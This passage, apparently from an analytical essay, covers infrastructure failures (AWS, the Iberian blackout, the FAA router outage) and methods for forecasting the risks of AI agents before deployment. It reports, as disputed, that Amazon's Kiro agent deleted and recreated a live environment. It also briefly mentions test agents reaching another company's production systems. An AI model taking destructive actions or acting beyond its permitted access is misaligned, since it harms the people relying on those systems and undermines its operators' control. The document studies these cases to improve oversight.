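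AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the race condition. It also announced new tests of EC2's recovery process and a limit on how much capacity a load balancer can remove when health checks fail.

### Two accounts of the Kiro incident

In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, stopped working for about 13 hours in one region in mainland China. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) collects coverage of a Financial Times report that relied on unnamed Amazon employees. In their account, engineers allowed Kiro, an Amazon AI coding tool, to make changes, and Kiro chose to delete and recreate part of the working environment.

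Amazon blames the interruption on a user's error in configuring a role, the set of permissions that sets what a person or program may do. It argues that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or with a manual action. It calls the event "extremely limited" because it affected one service in one of 39 regions and prompted no customer inquiries. Amazon also rejects the newspaper's claim that there was a second incident. In its statement, it neither confirms nor denies that Kiro deleted the environment.

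If the employees are right, the engineers mispredicted the agent's behaviour. They presumably expected a modest repair, but the agent removed something that was in use. Kiro may also have mispredicted the effect of its action, for instance by underestimating how long rebuilding the environment would take, but nobody has published what it forecast. If Amazon is right, whoever set up the role mispredicted what it would let the tool do.

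Both accounts can be true, because the damage required both a destructive choice and a role that permitted it. For example, if an agent chooses a destructive repair in one task in 1,000, and one role in 50 is too broad, the agent will do damage in one task in 50,000, assuming the two are independent. An engineer who is certain that the role is correct will put the risk at zero, but if the role is too broad, the real risk is one in 1,000.

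Amazon is right that other tools could cause the same failure, but its comparison omits how often they would. If an engineer with the same broad role would delete a live environment once in 100,000 tasks and the agent would do so once in 1,000, the misconfiguration is a hundred times as likely to cause a deletion with the agent. Amazon has not published these rates.

Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems. This could help under either explanation, since a second engineer might notice a role with broad permissions or a drastic plan. There is much less public evidence than for the DynamoDB failure, and it comes from anonymous employees and a company defending its own product. The AI Incident Database lists AI as the main cause, but software made that classification from press coverage, so it adds no independent evidence.

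In July 2026, OpenAI agents still being tested reached another company's production systems, so mistaken forecasts of an agent's possible effects matter even before deployment.

### Damping and voltage in the Iberian blackout

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. The two countries have nearly 60 million people, and restoring the last supplies took around 17 hours, according to the UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026). ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate.

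In the half hour before the blackout, operators had to deal with a different danger when power began to oscillate, or swing back and forth across the grid, at 12:03 and again at 12:19. Such swings can grow quickly. In the western North American blackout of 1996, swings on the lines between California and Oregon grew from about 25 to 1,600 megawatts in some 70 seconds, according to *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes* (Venkatasubramanian, Menuka and colleagues, 2026).

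The French and Spanish operators had a joint protocol for stopping oscillations. They reconnected high-voltage lines in Spain and reduced exports to France. Bialek, in *Iberian blackout*, counts ten reconnected lines, while Venkatasubramanian and colleagues count eleven. The operators also switched off some shunt reactors, devices that lower voltage, because the voltage had dropped too far during the oscillations.

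The damping ratio, $\zeta$, measures how fast an oscillation dies away. When $\zeta$ is small, each swing is roughly $e^{-2\pi\zeta}$ times the size of the one before. Venkatasubramanian and colleagues report that the damping ratio rose from near zero to about 6% at the end of the first oscillation and about 4% at the end of the second. At 6%, each swing is about 31% smaller than the last, and at 4%, about 22% smaller.

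EPRI, a US power research institute, also estimated damping close to zero during the oscillations and took this as a sign that the operators' steps were relatively ineffective. Damping could have stayed low during each oscillation and risen at its end, so the measurements may be compatible. But a rise at the end doesn't prove that the operators caused it. A malfunctioning power converter drove the first oscillation, which could have ended because the converter stopped.

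### Why stopping the swings raised the voltage

Reactive power is the part of the power in an alternating-current grid that moves back and forth without doing any work. Adding it raises the voltage, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. A transmission line does both. In a simplified form of the equations used by Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, the reactive power it adds is

$$Q \approx BV^2 - XI^2$$

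Here $V$ is the voltage, $I$ is the current, and $B$ and $X$ are fixed properties of the line. Suppose a line produces 100 units of reactive power and also absorbs 100, so it has no net effect. If the current halves, the line absorbs only 25 units and adds a net 75 to the grid.

Reconnecting lines spreads the same power over more lines, and exporting less reduces the power they carry. Both steps therefore reduced the current in Spanish lines, which raised the voltage. Switching off reactors raised the voltage directly.

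ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) concludes that the protocol damped the oscillations and that the voltage rose but stayed within the operating range. According to Modern Power Systems, a Spanish government committee also found that the steps worked but raised the voltage. The operators' forecast was therefore accurate by the protocol's standard. Operators later reconnected some reactors, which helped steady the voltage until 12:32.

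The voltage then rose fast. Many Spanish wind and solar plants ran at a fixed power factor, which means they absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. Between 12:32:00 and 12:32:48, large plants of this kind cut their output by about 500 megawatts. Albustami and Taha estimate that, as a result, they absorbed about 100 megavars less reactive power. Then protective equipment started disconnecting plants.

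| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 megawatts of generation disconnected in Granada, which had been absorbing 165 megavars |
| 12:33:16 | 727 megawatts disconnected in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 megawatts disconnected across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fell out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnected |

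Each disconnected plant stopped absorbing reactive power, which raised the voltage for the remaining plants. This is tight coupling, in which parts are connected so directly that a disturbance spreads before anyone can step in. Spain's operators switched reactors by hand. They had 58% of the reactor capacity connected at 12:32 and could not connect the rest in time.

When a grid loses generation, its frequency drops, and automatic systems usually respond by disconnecting some customers. In Spain and Portugal this worked as designed but did not help. Those customers had also been absorbing reactive power, so Bialek counts their disconnection among the causes of the further voltage rise.

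Operators couldn't rely on the voltage limit as a warning. The voltage on Spain's main grid was 417.9 kilovolts when the Granada generation disconnected, below the upper limit of 435. Protective equipment at many plants measured the voltage on the plant's own side of a transformer, where it could already be too high.

### How much the damping steps contributed

Bialek attributes the blackout directly to "overlooked interactions" between oscillations and voltage control, and to inadequate voltage control in Spain, but adds that the voltage rise was not unexpected. Operators knew their steps would raise the voltage. The overlooked interaction was between that rise and a grid with too little fast equipment to lower the voltage.

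Red Eléctrica (2025), Spain's grid operator, acknowledged that its daily calculations always assumed that every plant would meet its legal obligations, but ENTSO-E's panel found that some conventional plants did not provide the required voltage support. Bialek counted only ten such plants supplying continuous voltage control on the day of the April 2025 blackout. If ten plants each have an independent 95% chance of complying, the chance that they all comply is about 60%.

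The damping steps were one of many factors in the collapse. ENTSO-E also lists gaps in voltage control, differences in how countries regulate voltage, rapid cuts in output and the disconnection of generators. Albustami and Taha simulated 185 events on four standard grids. Reconnecting lines and reducing exports never caused further plants to disconnect, whereas plant disconnections and sudden output cuts often did. Export reductions used up at most 7% of any plant's remaining voltage margin. These results suggest that the damping steps made the Spanish grid more vulnerable but did not trigger the collapse, although none of the four grids was Spain's.

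Leaving the oscillations alone would also have been risky. In a model that reproduces the 1996 blackout, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues disconnected one of three lines between Oregon and California, and the damping ratio fell from 4.8% to −4.1%. Negative damping makes each swing larger than the last, here by about 29%. Nobody can know for certain whether Spain would have blacked out earlier if its operators had done nothing.

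### A router installation that stopped US flights

On the afternoon of 13 November 2026, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped all departures nationwide for more than four hours, the longest such stop since the attacks of 11 September 2001. Military Aerospace's *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide* reports that about 3,500 aircraft were in the air and landed safely. According to Travel Noire (2026), the stop affected over 1.5 million passengers.

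The contractor L3Harris runs the FAA's telecommunications network and is replacing its copper lines with optical fibre. That day, one of its technicians was installing a router at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas, when the network began to receive about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. The attempts overwhelmed the network's older equipment. Radio and radar signals became unreliable at 17 of the 22 centres that direct high-altitude traffic, at times on both the main and the backup lines.

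NDTV Profit's *One Router, Over 9,000 Canceled Flights* (2026) describes the router work as routine maintenance and reports that officials found no evidence of AI involvement. FAA head Bryan Bedford told Congress he was surprised that a device at one remote site could overwhelm the network, according to Inquisitr's *FAA chief Bryan Bedford says botched router install caused nationwide ground stop* (2026).

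L3Harris's record supported its confidence. The company said it had completed similar upgrades at thousands of sites without disrupting air traffic control (Los Angeles Times, *FAA leader faces Congress*, 2026). But only 68 routers of the same model were already in operation (WPXI, *Routers’ ‘incompatibility’ was cause of nationwide ground stop, FAA contractor says*, 2026).

The forecast depends greatly on which of those two records an analyst uses. If "thousands" means 3,000 upgrades with no failure, the analyst can rule out, with 95% confidence, a failure rate above 0.1%. With 68 installations and no failure, the analyst can rule out only rates above about 4%. The FAA expects to convert more than 3,600 routers, so even a rate of 0.1% would mean three or four failures.

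Neither record matches the technician's situation. FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop* quotes Bedford's testimony that an attempt to install the router failed on 21 October. When the technician returned on 13 November, he again had considerable difficulty, because the main fibre line had a fault he didn't know about. He "ultimately forced it through", and the router flooded the network over a backup copper line. The relevant base rate is for installations that have already failed once and are going badly again, and nobody has published one.

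### Disagreement about the cause

Bedford's explanation is preliminary, and the companies dispute the cause. Their accounts point to different bad forecasts.

| Who | Explanation | Forecast that would have been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| FAA | A technician forced an installation through on a faulty line | That it was safe to continue after the router failed to configure itself |
| L3Harris | Two types of router were incompatible, and a recent change from copper to fibre made this worse | That years of testing had shown the equipment would work together |
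| Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which owns the router's maker, Juniper | The routers worked as intended | That the old network could cope with a router behaving normally |

L3Harris's account has become more specific. Hanson (2026) notes in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* that in the first days after the failure, the company said it took the disruption seriously and had finished over 70% of the move to fibre. It did not blame incompatible routers until 30 November. It said it had asked the router's manufacturer to modify the software, but Hewlett Packard Enterprise said the next day that it had received no such request. The Vanguard USA's *FAA Traces Nationwide Ground Stop to New Routers* (2026) includes the company's statement that its routers "did not fail".

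A second router, in Amarillo, Texas, also sent excessive traffic. A single forced installation in Arkansas does not easily explain this, which gives some support to the idea that the cause was the router's settings or how the two networks interacted. The sources conflict on timing. The Los Angeles Times reports that the Texas router had been in place for a few weeks, whereas a union of FAA technicians said that both routers were updated that Friday. In early December, US Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy asked for an independent investigation of L3Harris's management of the network.

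All three explanations involve the same missed interaction between a new device at one site and an old network that let the device's traffic spread across the country. According to Travel Noire, Bedford told lawmakers that the failure had exposed a previously undetected weakness in the network's design. The FAA has since suspended further installations and disabled the flood-causing function on about 60 similar routers.

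After a related router outage in November 2009, the FAA introduced procedures to make network changes safer. WSB Radio's *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop* reports that FAA chief Bedford no longer thinks they have been effective. Another related failure, in September 2025, stopped flights at Dallas's two main airports for about five hours. In CBS News' *Outdated infrastructure is to blame for hours long ground stop*, the FAA says L3Harris had failed to make sure the backups worked.

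### Selection and hindsight

Officials investigate failures, and almost nobody writes a report on a router installation that went well. Failure reports therefore can't show how often such actions fail, or even which features make them dangerous. For any feature $F$, such as a hidden connection between two parts of a system,

$$P(\text{failure}\mid F)=P(\text{failure})\times\frac{P(F\mid\text{failure})}{P(F)}$$

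Suppose every failed intervention involved a hidden connection. If half of all interventions involve one, a hidden connection doubles the risk of failure relative to the average intervention, but if one in a hundred does, it multiplies that risk by a hundred. Failure reports can help estimate $P(F\mid\text{failure})$, the share of failed interventions that involved a hidden connection, but an operator also needs records of successful interventions to estimate $P(F)$, the share of all interventions that involve one.

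Even warning signs may be missing from official records. European grid operators classify incidents by fixed criteria. The oscillations before the April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal met none of these criteria, according to the section of ENTSO-E's report reproduced in *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025 en España y Portugal* (2026). A search of classified incidents would therefore miss any similar oscillations that ended harmlessly on other days.

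A single failure also doesn't prove overconfidence. If L3Harris had given each of 3,000 upgrades a 99.9% chance of success, it should have expected three failures. One failure would be no reason to lower that estimate, but a nationwide stop would still be a reason to reconsider how bad a failure could be. Bedford was surprised by how far the fault spread, and AWS had no procedure for EC2's collapse after the database recovered. In both cases, the clearest evidence of a bad forecast is the extent of the failure, which a probability of success doesn't describe.

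Hindsight makes failures look more predictable than they were. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975 that people who know an event's outcome tend to overestimate how likely it had seemed beforehand. An investigator who works backwards from a blackout finds weaknesses that contributed to it, but many of the same weaknesses were present on days without a blackout.

Experts disagree about how foreseeable the Iberian blackout was. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) calls it the first of its kind. UKERC, writing a year afterwards, judges that the conditions "should not have been unexpected or unmanageable". Albustami and Taha think that the exact sequence of events would have been hard to predict but that the weaknesses behind it were visible, including slow manual reactors and small voltage margins.

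They also built a tool to detect such dangers and tested it on a simulated 2,000-bus grid in a similar condition. Before the voltage rose, the tool flagged the cut in renewable output that would start the collapse. It also flagged 45 of the other 73 events they tested. Many of these warnings were justified, since full simulation found 33 dangerous events. But an operator who received all 46 warnings would not have known which event was coming.

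Evidence from before a failure is less vulnerable to hindsight. According to UKERC, Spain's grid operator had already recognised that renewable plants needed to help control voltage and was waiting for regulators to approve new rules. The failed installation in October also gave L3Harris a warning before the flights stopped. AWS's account of the DynamoDB failure mentions no comparable warning.

The people involved rarely published what they expected, and none of the public accounts gives a probability.

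| Failure | Public evidence of what people expected |
|---|---|
| DynamoDB | AWS's description of its design, published after the failure |
| Cost Explorer | None |
| Iberian blackout | The protocol, and the assumption in daily calculations that plants would comply |
| US flights | L3Harris's past upgrades and Bedford's surprise, both described after the failure |

Nobody can therefore measure how overconfident these people were. The accounts also come partly from organisations with something to gain or lose. Duffy, for example, raised his funding request for modernising air traffic control from $30 billion to $50 billion after the flights stopped, which gives his department a reason to stress the age of the equipment. ENTSO-E's panel was better protected from such pressures because experts from unaffected grid operators led it and its task was to explain the blackout without assigning liability.

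The DynamoDB failure, the Iberian blackout and the flight stoppage show that people can misjudge an intervention on infrastructure without any AI involved, but they aren't evidence that AI agents would do better or worse. Of the four failures, only the Cost Explorer outage may have involved an agent, and a single disputed case can't establish a rate. A fair comparison would require counting the changes that agents and engineers each make to similar production systems, and how many of those changes cause harm.

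## Correcting forecasts before deployment

Before giving an agent authority over a grid or a cloud platform, an operator can write down what it expects to happen, with probabilities, and correct those probabilities. The corrections draw on records of similar projects, on experts whose accuracy has been tested, or on the agent's own past errors. All of them assume that the next case will resemble past ones in some way, but an agent can make that assumption false.

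### Writing a forecast that someone can score

The research and advisory company Gartner (2026) predicted in February that misconfigured AI in cyber-physical systems will "shut down national critical infrastructure in a G20 country" by 2028. It defines cyber-physical systems as engineered systems that use sensing, computing and control to interact with the physical world, including industrial control systems, robots and drones. It doesn't define the other terms or give a probability.

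Checking whether the wording of such a forecast covers past failures can reveal gaps. The wording would not clearly cover any of the four failures below, and each shows a different problem with it.

| Failure | What the wording would have to settle |
|---|---|
| DynamoDB, October 2025 | Does software that follows fixed rules count as AI, and does a cloud platform count as a cyber-physical system? |
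| Cost Explorer, December 2025 | Is an agent "misconfigured" if someone gave it permissions that were too broad? |
| Iberian blackout, April 2025 | Is Spain a G20 country? The European Union is a member, but Spain itself is only a permanent guest. |
| US flights, November 2026 | Is the air traffic system "shut down" if no flights can leave but those in the air land safely? |

"Misconfigured" is the hardest term to define because companies have an interest in how people use it. Amazon blamed the Cost Explorer outage on a badly configured role. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* quotes a critic who complained that Anthropic, in a letter to Congress, described incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders as "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration". Anthropic later retreated from the letter. Gartner analyst Wam Voster suggests that the next great failure may come from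 a flawed update script or a misplaced decimal. A definition that included these would cover most software faults.

The deadline is also ambiguous, since "by 2028" could mean before that year starts or before it ends. A version that someone could score might read:

There is an estimated 10% chance that, before 1 January 2029, a command from a system with a learned model will cut off electricity to at least one million customers in a G20 member state for at least an hour. The forecast will be judged against a report from the national regulator or grid operator published before 2030.

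The 10% is only an example. This version drops "misconfigured" and covers only electricity, so water, transport and communications would each need their own threshold.

Even a precise version of Gartner's forecast would give a single operator very little information. Suppose each of the 19 individual countries in the G20 has an independent 2% chance of such a failure each year. The chance of at least one failure over three years is then 1 − 0.98⁵⁷, or about 68%. The forecast could therefore be more likely than not to come true even though each country had a 98% chance of avoiding a failure in any given year.

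An operator needs forecasts about its own system. If an agent will restart a slow service, for example, the operator could forecast that the service will answer 99% of requests ten minutes after the restart, that no service that depends on it will slow by more than a fifth, and that nobody will have to reverse the change within an hour. The operator should give each forecast its own probability, name the data that will show whether it came true, and record all of this before the agent acts.

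Forecasts work better as numbers than as words. In 1951 the US intelligence analyst Sherman Kent asked colleagues what they had meant by a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would invade Yugoslavia. They had all agreed to the phrase, but their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues later took more than 800,000 numerical forecasts from a geopolitical forecasting tournament and rounded them to a few categories, as if the forecasters had used words. Rounding made the forecasts less accurate, and the best forecasters lost the most accuracy.

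Scoring can do little to correct forecasts of the rarest and worst outcomes, which may not happen for decades. An operator can instead forecast events that often precede them, such as a power line loaded above 95% of its limit or an engineer stepping in to cancel a command. These events happen often enough to score the forecasts within months, although predicting them well doesn't guarantee a good forecast of a blackout.

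### Starting from comparable projects

People who plan a project usually build their forecast from its parts, adding up the cost and time of each step. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued in 1979 that planners should instead start from the results of similar past projects, since a plan seldom includes the unexpected problems that those projects met. The Danish economist Bent Flyvbjerg turned this into a procedure, reference-class forecasting:

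1. Choose a class of completed projects that resemble the new one.
2. Collect the forecast and the result for each, to get the whole distribution of errors as well as the average.
3. Decide how much risk of an overrun is acceptable, and raise the estimate by the matching amount.
4. Move away from that figure only on strong evidence that the new project differs.

In 2002 Flyvbjerg, Mette Skamris Holm and Søren Buhl published data on 258 transport projects in 20 countries. Nearly nine in ten had cost more than forecast.

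| Type of project | Number | Average cost overrun |
|---|---|---|
| Rail | 58 | 45% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 33 | 34% |
| Roads | 167 | 20% |

Overruns had not shrunk in 70 years, although planners had had plenty of time to learn from them.

The engineering firm Arup used the procedure in 2004 to review a planned tram line in Edinburgh. The promoters had estimated a base cost of £255 million and added an allowance that brought the total to about £320 million. Among past rail projects, half had gone over budget by more than 40% and a fifth by more than 57%. Arup therefore calculated that a budget of £357 million would have an even chance of covering the cost, and £400 million an 80% chance. Nobody built that line, so the correction was never tested. The city did build part of another line, which cost £776 million against an approved budget of £545 million.

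Jordy Batselier and Mario Vanhoucke provided better evidence in 2016 by comparing forecasting methods on 56 completed projects. Reference-class forecasts were the most accurate for cost and time, especially when the class closely resembled the project. In the tournament that supplied Friedman's data, some volunteers received less than an hour of training, which included advice to look for comparison classes. Their Brier scores were 6% to 11% better than those of untrained volunteers.

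Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui dispute Flyvbjerg's account of the overruns. They argue that he measured from early estimates, made before anyone had settled the design, so part of each "overrun" paid for a bigger project than the original forecast described. This objection matters more to an operator who wants to know whether the planners were biased than to one who wants to predict the final cost.

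The average can also hide a minority of very large overruns. Flyvbjerg and Alexander Budzier examined 1,471 IT projects in 2011 and found an average overrun of 27%, but one project in six went over by an average of 200%. The other five sixths must therefore have come in about 8% under budget on average. A manager who had seen only a few projects would probably have seen mostly successes.

### Choosing the class for a new kind of agent

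In *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), Flyvbjerg and Dan Gardner give an average cost overrun of 8% for power transmission projects and 73% for IT projects. A project to install an agent that switches transmission lines is both kinds of project. If its budget is £10 million, the expected cost is £10.8 million using the power transmission average and £17.3 million using the IT average. The IT average looks more relevant because an agent is software, but a sponsor who wants approval has a reason to prefer the lower one.

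The UK Treasury's guidance on optimism bias limits that freedom. The consultancy Mott MacDonald reviewed 50 large public projects for the Treasury in 2002 and derived a range of adjustments for each type. For standard civil engineering, planners should add between 3% and 44% to the capital cost. For equipment and development, which includes software and leading-edge projects, the range is 10% to 200%. Planners start at the top of the range and must justify any reduction by showing that they have dealt with particular causes of overruns, such as a poorly defined specification. The estimate for the £10 million agent would therefore start at £30 million. The upper limits are rough because they come from only 50 projects.

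Cost is also the wrong measure for many decisions about agents, because an installation can finish on budget and then black out a city. A forecast of the risk of harm has to use a reference class of interventions, and the result can depend heavily on which interventions are included. For the L3Harris router installations, the record of thousands of past upgrades implied a far lower risk than the record of the 68 routers of the same model.

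An operator doesn't have to choose one class and ignore the other. If the broad class has a failure rate $r$, and the narrow class has $k$ failures in $n$ cases, a combined estimate is

$$\hat{p}=\frac{k+mr}{n+m}$$

This is shrinkage, with the broad class as the prior and $m$ as the number of narrow cases that carry the same weight as the broad record. Suppose 2% of all automated changes on a platform cause an incident, and a new agent has made 50 changes without one. If the operator sets $m$ to 100, the estimated incident rate for the agent is 2/150, or 1.3%. If the operator sets $m$ to 10, the estimate is 0.2/60, or 0.3%.

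The data can't determine $m$ for a new kind of agent, because that requires knowing how closely such agents resemble older software. An operator that has deployed several agents could check how well the broad rate predicted each one. Without such a history, an operator can calculate the risk under several reasonable reference classes and see whether the decision changes. If the agent looks acceptable only under the most favorable one, the forecast is too uncertain to justify unsupervised control.

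Model updates make forecasts harder to correct. A vendor may replace the model behind an agent several times a year, and it is then unclear whether the record of the agent's past actions still applies. Ignoring that record wastes evidence, but giving it full weight means assuming that the new version has no new faults.

### Weighting experts by their record

Where no good reference class exists, operators have to ask experts. In forecasting studies of nudges and other field experiments, confident forecasters tended to be less accurate. The studies also show that averaging forecasts can't remove optimism that all the forecasters share. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked at Delft University of Technology, developed a method for testing experts before using their answers.

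Each expert first answers ten or more calibration questions, whose answers the organisers know but the experts don't. For each question, the expert estimates the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for the true value. These divide the possible answers into four ranges, which should contain the true value 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

The organisers compare those expected shares, $p_i$, with the actual shares, $s_i$, over $n$ questions:

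$$D = 2n\sum_{i=1}^{4}s_i\ln\frac{s_i}{p_i}$$

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance, calculated from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. A second score measures how informative the expert's ranges are, so that experts don't gain by giving very wide ones. The expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if the calibration score falls below a cut-off.

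Suppose two experts each answer 20 questions by giving a 90% range. A perfectly calibrated expert would expect the truth to fall outside two of the ranges. It falls outside four of Ana's, twice above and twice below, and outside eight of Ben's.

| | Times outside the 90% range | $D$ | Calibration | Informativeness | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 of 20 | 1.8 | 0.62 | 1 | 98% |
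| Ben | 8 of 20 | 12.4 | 0.006 | 2 | 2% |

Ben's ranges are twice as informative, but this barely raises his weight because his calibration is so poor. With a calibration cut-off of 0.05, his weight would be zero.

Abigail Colson and Roger Cooke analysed 33 applications of Cooke's method for weighting experts' forecasts and found that most of the experts had calibration scores below 0.05. They also set the weights using some of the calibration questions and tested the combined forecast on the rest. The weighted forecast beat a simple average in 26 of the 33 studies. An earlier test by Robert Clemen found a much weaker advantage, so the gain is probably real but not large in every case.

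Governments have used the method for hazards with few precedents. Scientists on Montserrat have relied on it since the 1990s to estimate the danger from the island's volcano, and American and European nuclear regulators used it to study the consequences of reactor accidents.

The method works only if accuracy on the calibration questions carries over to the real one. For a cloud agent, the organisers could draw questions from incident logs, such as how many of last year's 400 automatic restarts needed a second repair, or how long the slowest tenth of them took. An engineer who answers these well understands the platform but may still have no idea how a new agent will behave, and nobody can write questions about failures that no agent has yet had. The method would then give the most weight to whoever best understands the old system.

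### Recalibrating stated confidence

An agent that has already made many forecasts provides its own calibration questions. The operator can pair each stated probability with what happened and fit a curve that turns future statements into more accurate ones. John Platt proposed the most common version in 1999 for a kind of classifier. Applied to a stated probability $p$, the corrected probability $p'$ satisfies

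$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'}=a\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}+b$$

The operator chooses $a$ and $b$ so that the corrected probabilities fit the recorded outcomes as closely as possible.

Suppose an agent's actions succeed 70% of the time when it forecasts a 90% chance of success, and 40% of the time when it forecasts 60%. The curve through those two points has $a = 0.70$ and $b = -0.69$. It corrects a new forecast of 80% to 57%, and one of 99% to 93%.

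Recalibrating a model's confidence scores can remove most of the average calibration error with little computation. In 2017 Chuan Guo and colleagues used a one-parameter version on a neural network that sorted images into 100 categories, reducing the network's calibration error from 16.5% to 1.3%.

Recalibration doesn't change discrimination, because the curve keeps every forecast in the same order. When Kaddour and colleagues corrected GPT's estimates, good and bad patches stayed as hard to tell apart as before. Nearly all the corrected estimates would lie close to the model's average success rate. If the operator let the agent act alone only when its estimate was above 95%, the corrected agent would almost never do so. Without the correction, it would have acted alone often and failed often. Recalibration therefore does some good even here, because it lets the operator see that the forecasts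 are uninformative.

When a record is too short to fit a curve, an operator can take the lower of two estimates. Kaddour and colleagues took the lower of the estimates made before and after the work, and GPT's calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.32. This method reduced the error much less than recalibration did, but it needs no past outcomes.

Recalibration is least reliable at the probabilities that matter most on critical infrastructure. In the example, the agent would have to output 99.95% before the corrected figure reached 99%. Only two points, at 60% and 90%, determined the curve, so its shape above 99% is a guess. An operator would need thousands of past forecasts in that range to check it.

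A change in conditions can also make the correction wrong. Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues (2019) recalibrated image classifiers on ordinary pictures and then tested them on increasingly distorted ones. The recalibrated networks did well on ordinary pictures but became overconfident again as the distortion grew. A correction curve fitted to an agent's forecasts from quiet weeks may fail in the same way during a storm.

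Like human approval, the operator's rules can bias the record used for refitting. Once software blocks every action with a corrected probability below 95%, later refits use only actions that already looked safe.

### Intervals built from past errors

Many forecasts predict a quantity, such as how long a restart will take or how much load a line will carry. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and Glenn Shafer set out in a 2005 book, uses past errors to calculate an interval for the next value. It does not assume that the errors follow a particular distribution.

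Suppose an agent has predicted the length of 99 restarts, and the operator has recorded how many seconds each prediction was off. The operator sorts these errors from smallest to largest and takes the 95th, say 20 seconds. If the agent predicts 45 seconds for the next restart, the operator adds and subtracts 20 seconds to get an interval of 25 to 65 seconds. An interval calculated this way will contain the restart's actual length at least 95% of the time.

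The proof takes a few lines. Assume the 100 cases, 99 old and one new, are exchangeable, which means that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among them (ties only help). The new value falls inside the interval if its error ranks 95th or lower, which has a probability of 95/100. In general, for a permitted miss rate $\alpha$ and $n$ past errors, the operator takes the $k$th smallest, where

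$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

The formula also shows when there is too little data. For 99% coverage, $k$ is 99, which selects the largest error on record. For 99.9% coverage, $k$ would be 100, but there are only 99 errors on record, so the only valid interval is infinitely wide. The operator needs at least 999 past cases for a finite interval at that level.

The coverage guarantee applies to an average over all cases. If nine restarts in ten happen under ordinary load and their intervals always contain the true value, overall coverage is 95% even when the intervals for restarts under heavy load contain it only half the time. An operator who cares about heavy load has to sort the errors from those cases separately, and will have far fewer errors to work with.

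### How an agent breaks the guarantee

Past errors can understate how far an agent overestimates its chosen plan, because picking the plan with the best estimate favors overestimated plans. Suppose the 99 past errors came from switching plans that engineers picked without comparing estimates, and that the errors follow a normal distribution. A 95% interval then extends 1.96 standard deviations either side of the estimate, so each plan has a 2.5% chance of being overestimated by more than that. If an agent compares ten equally good plans and carries out the one with the best estimate, the interval contains the true value only if none of the ten estimates is too high by more than 1.96 standard deviations. The probability of that is 0.975¹⁰, or 78%. With a hundred plans, it falls to 8%.

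This is the optimiser's curse again, and the operator can correct for it simply by building the interval using only errors on plans that the agent itself chose from the same number of candidates. Those plans and the next one the agent chooses are exchangeable as long as nothing else has changed.

An agent usually does change something else. Suppose it has learned to save money by removing spare servers, so restarts now wait for capacity and the prediction errors double. An interval that used to contain the outcome 95% of the time will contain it about 67% of the time if the errors are normally distributed. The operator can't fix this by collecting a longer record from before the change, because that record describes a system that still had the spare servers.

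One partial remedy applies when the agent picks among plans at random with known probabilities. The operator can then give more weight to past errors on plans the agent is now likely to pick. Clara Fannjiang and colleagues (2022) proved that this restores the guarantee when a model designs new proteins using what it learned from old ones. The method fails if the agent makes choices unlike any in the record, because weighting can't supply missing cases.

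Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès took another approach in 2021, which needs no knowledge of how the system is changing. After each case, the operator adjusts the miss rate used for the next interval:

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma\,(\alpha-\text{miss}_t)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the target miss rate, $\text{miss}_t$ is 1 if the last interval missed the actual value and 0 if it contained it, and $\gamma$ is a small step. With a target of 5% and a step of 0.01, a miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.0095, which widens the next interval. A hit raises $\alpha_t$ by 0.0005, which narrows the next interval slightly.

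Whatever the system does, if $\alpha_1=0.05$, the average miss rate over $T$ cases stays within $(0.95+\gamma)/(\gamma T)$ of the target. With $\gamma=0.01$, that bound is just under one percentage point after 10,000 cases but almost ten points after 1,000. In Gibbs and Candès's tests on share-price volatility, the miss rate of the adaptive intervals stayed near the target, while that of fixed intervals drifted away.

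The adaptive method restores the intended coverage on average over the long run, but it does not guarantee coverage in any particular hour. During a calm year it narrows the intervals until they miss about 5% of calm days, so they are too narrow when the first storm arrives. It widens them only after they have missed. With a record of 99 past forecast errors, five misses in a row would make the next interval infinitely wide. That interval would be certain to contain the outcome but useless to the operator, and the five actions taken before it may already have done damage.

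This method also requires knowing the outcome of one action before forecasting the next. It therefore works better for restarts, which finish in a minute, than for removing spare capacity, where the harm may appear months later.

### Imagining the failure in advance

Statistical corrections rely on errors that have already happened. To look for others, a team can hold a premortem, a procedure the psychologist Gary Klein described in 2007. After the team finishes its plan but before anyone approves it, the leader asks everyone to imagine that the plan has failed badly. Each person spends a few minutes alone writing down reasons for the failure. They then take turns reading out one reason at a time until all are listed, and the team changes the plan to address the most serious ones.

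Announcing an imagined failure helps because it makes criticism part of the task. An engineer who would hesitate to tell a manager that the new agent is dangerous can explain a failure that everyone has agreed to imagine. Having people work alone before the discussion stops the group from settling on the first idea.

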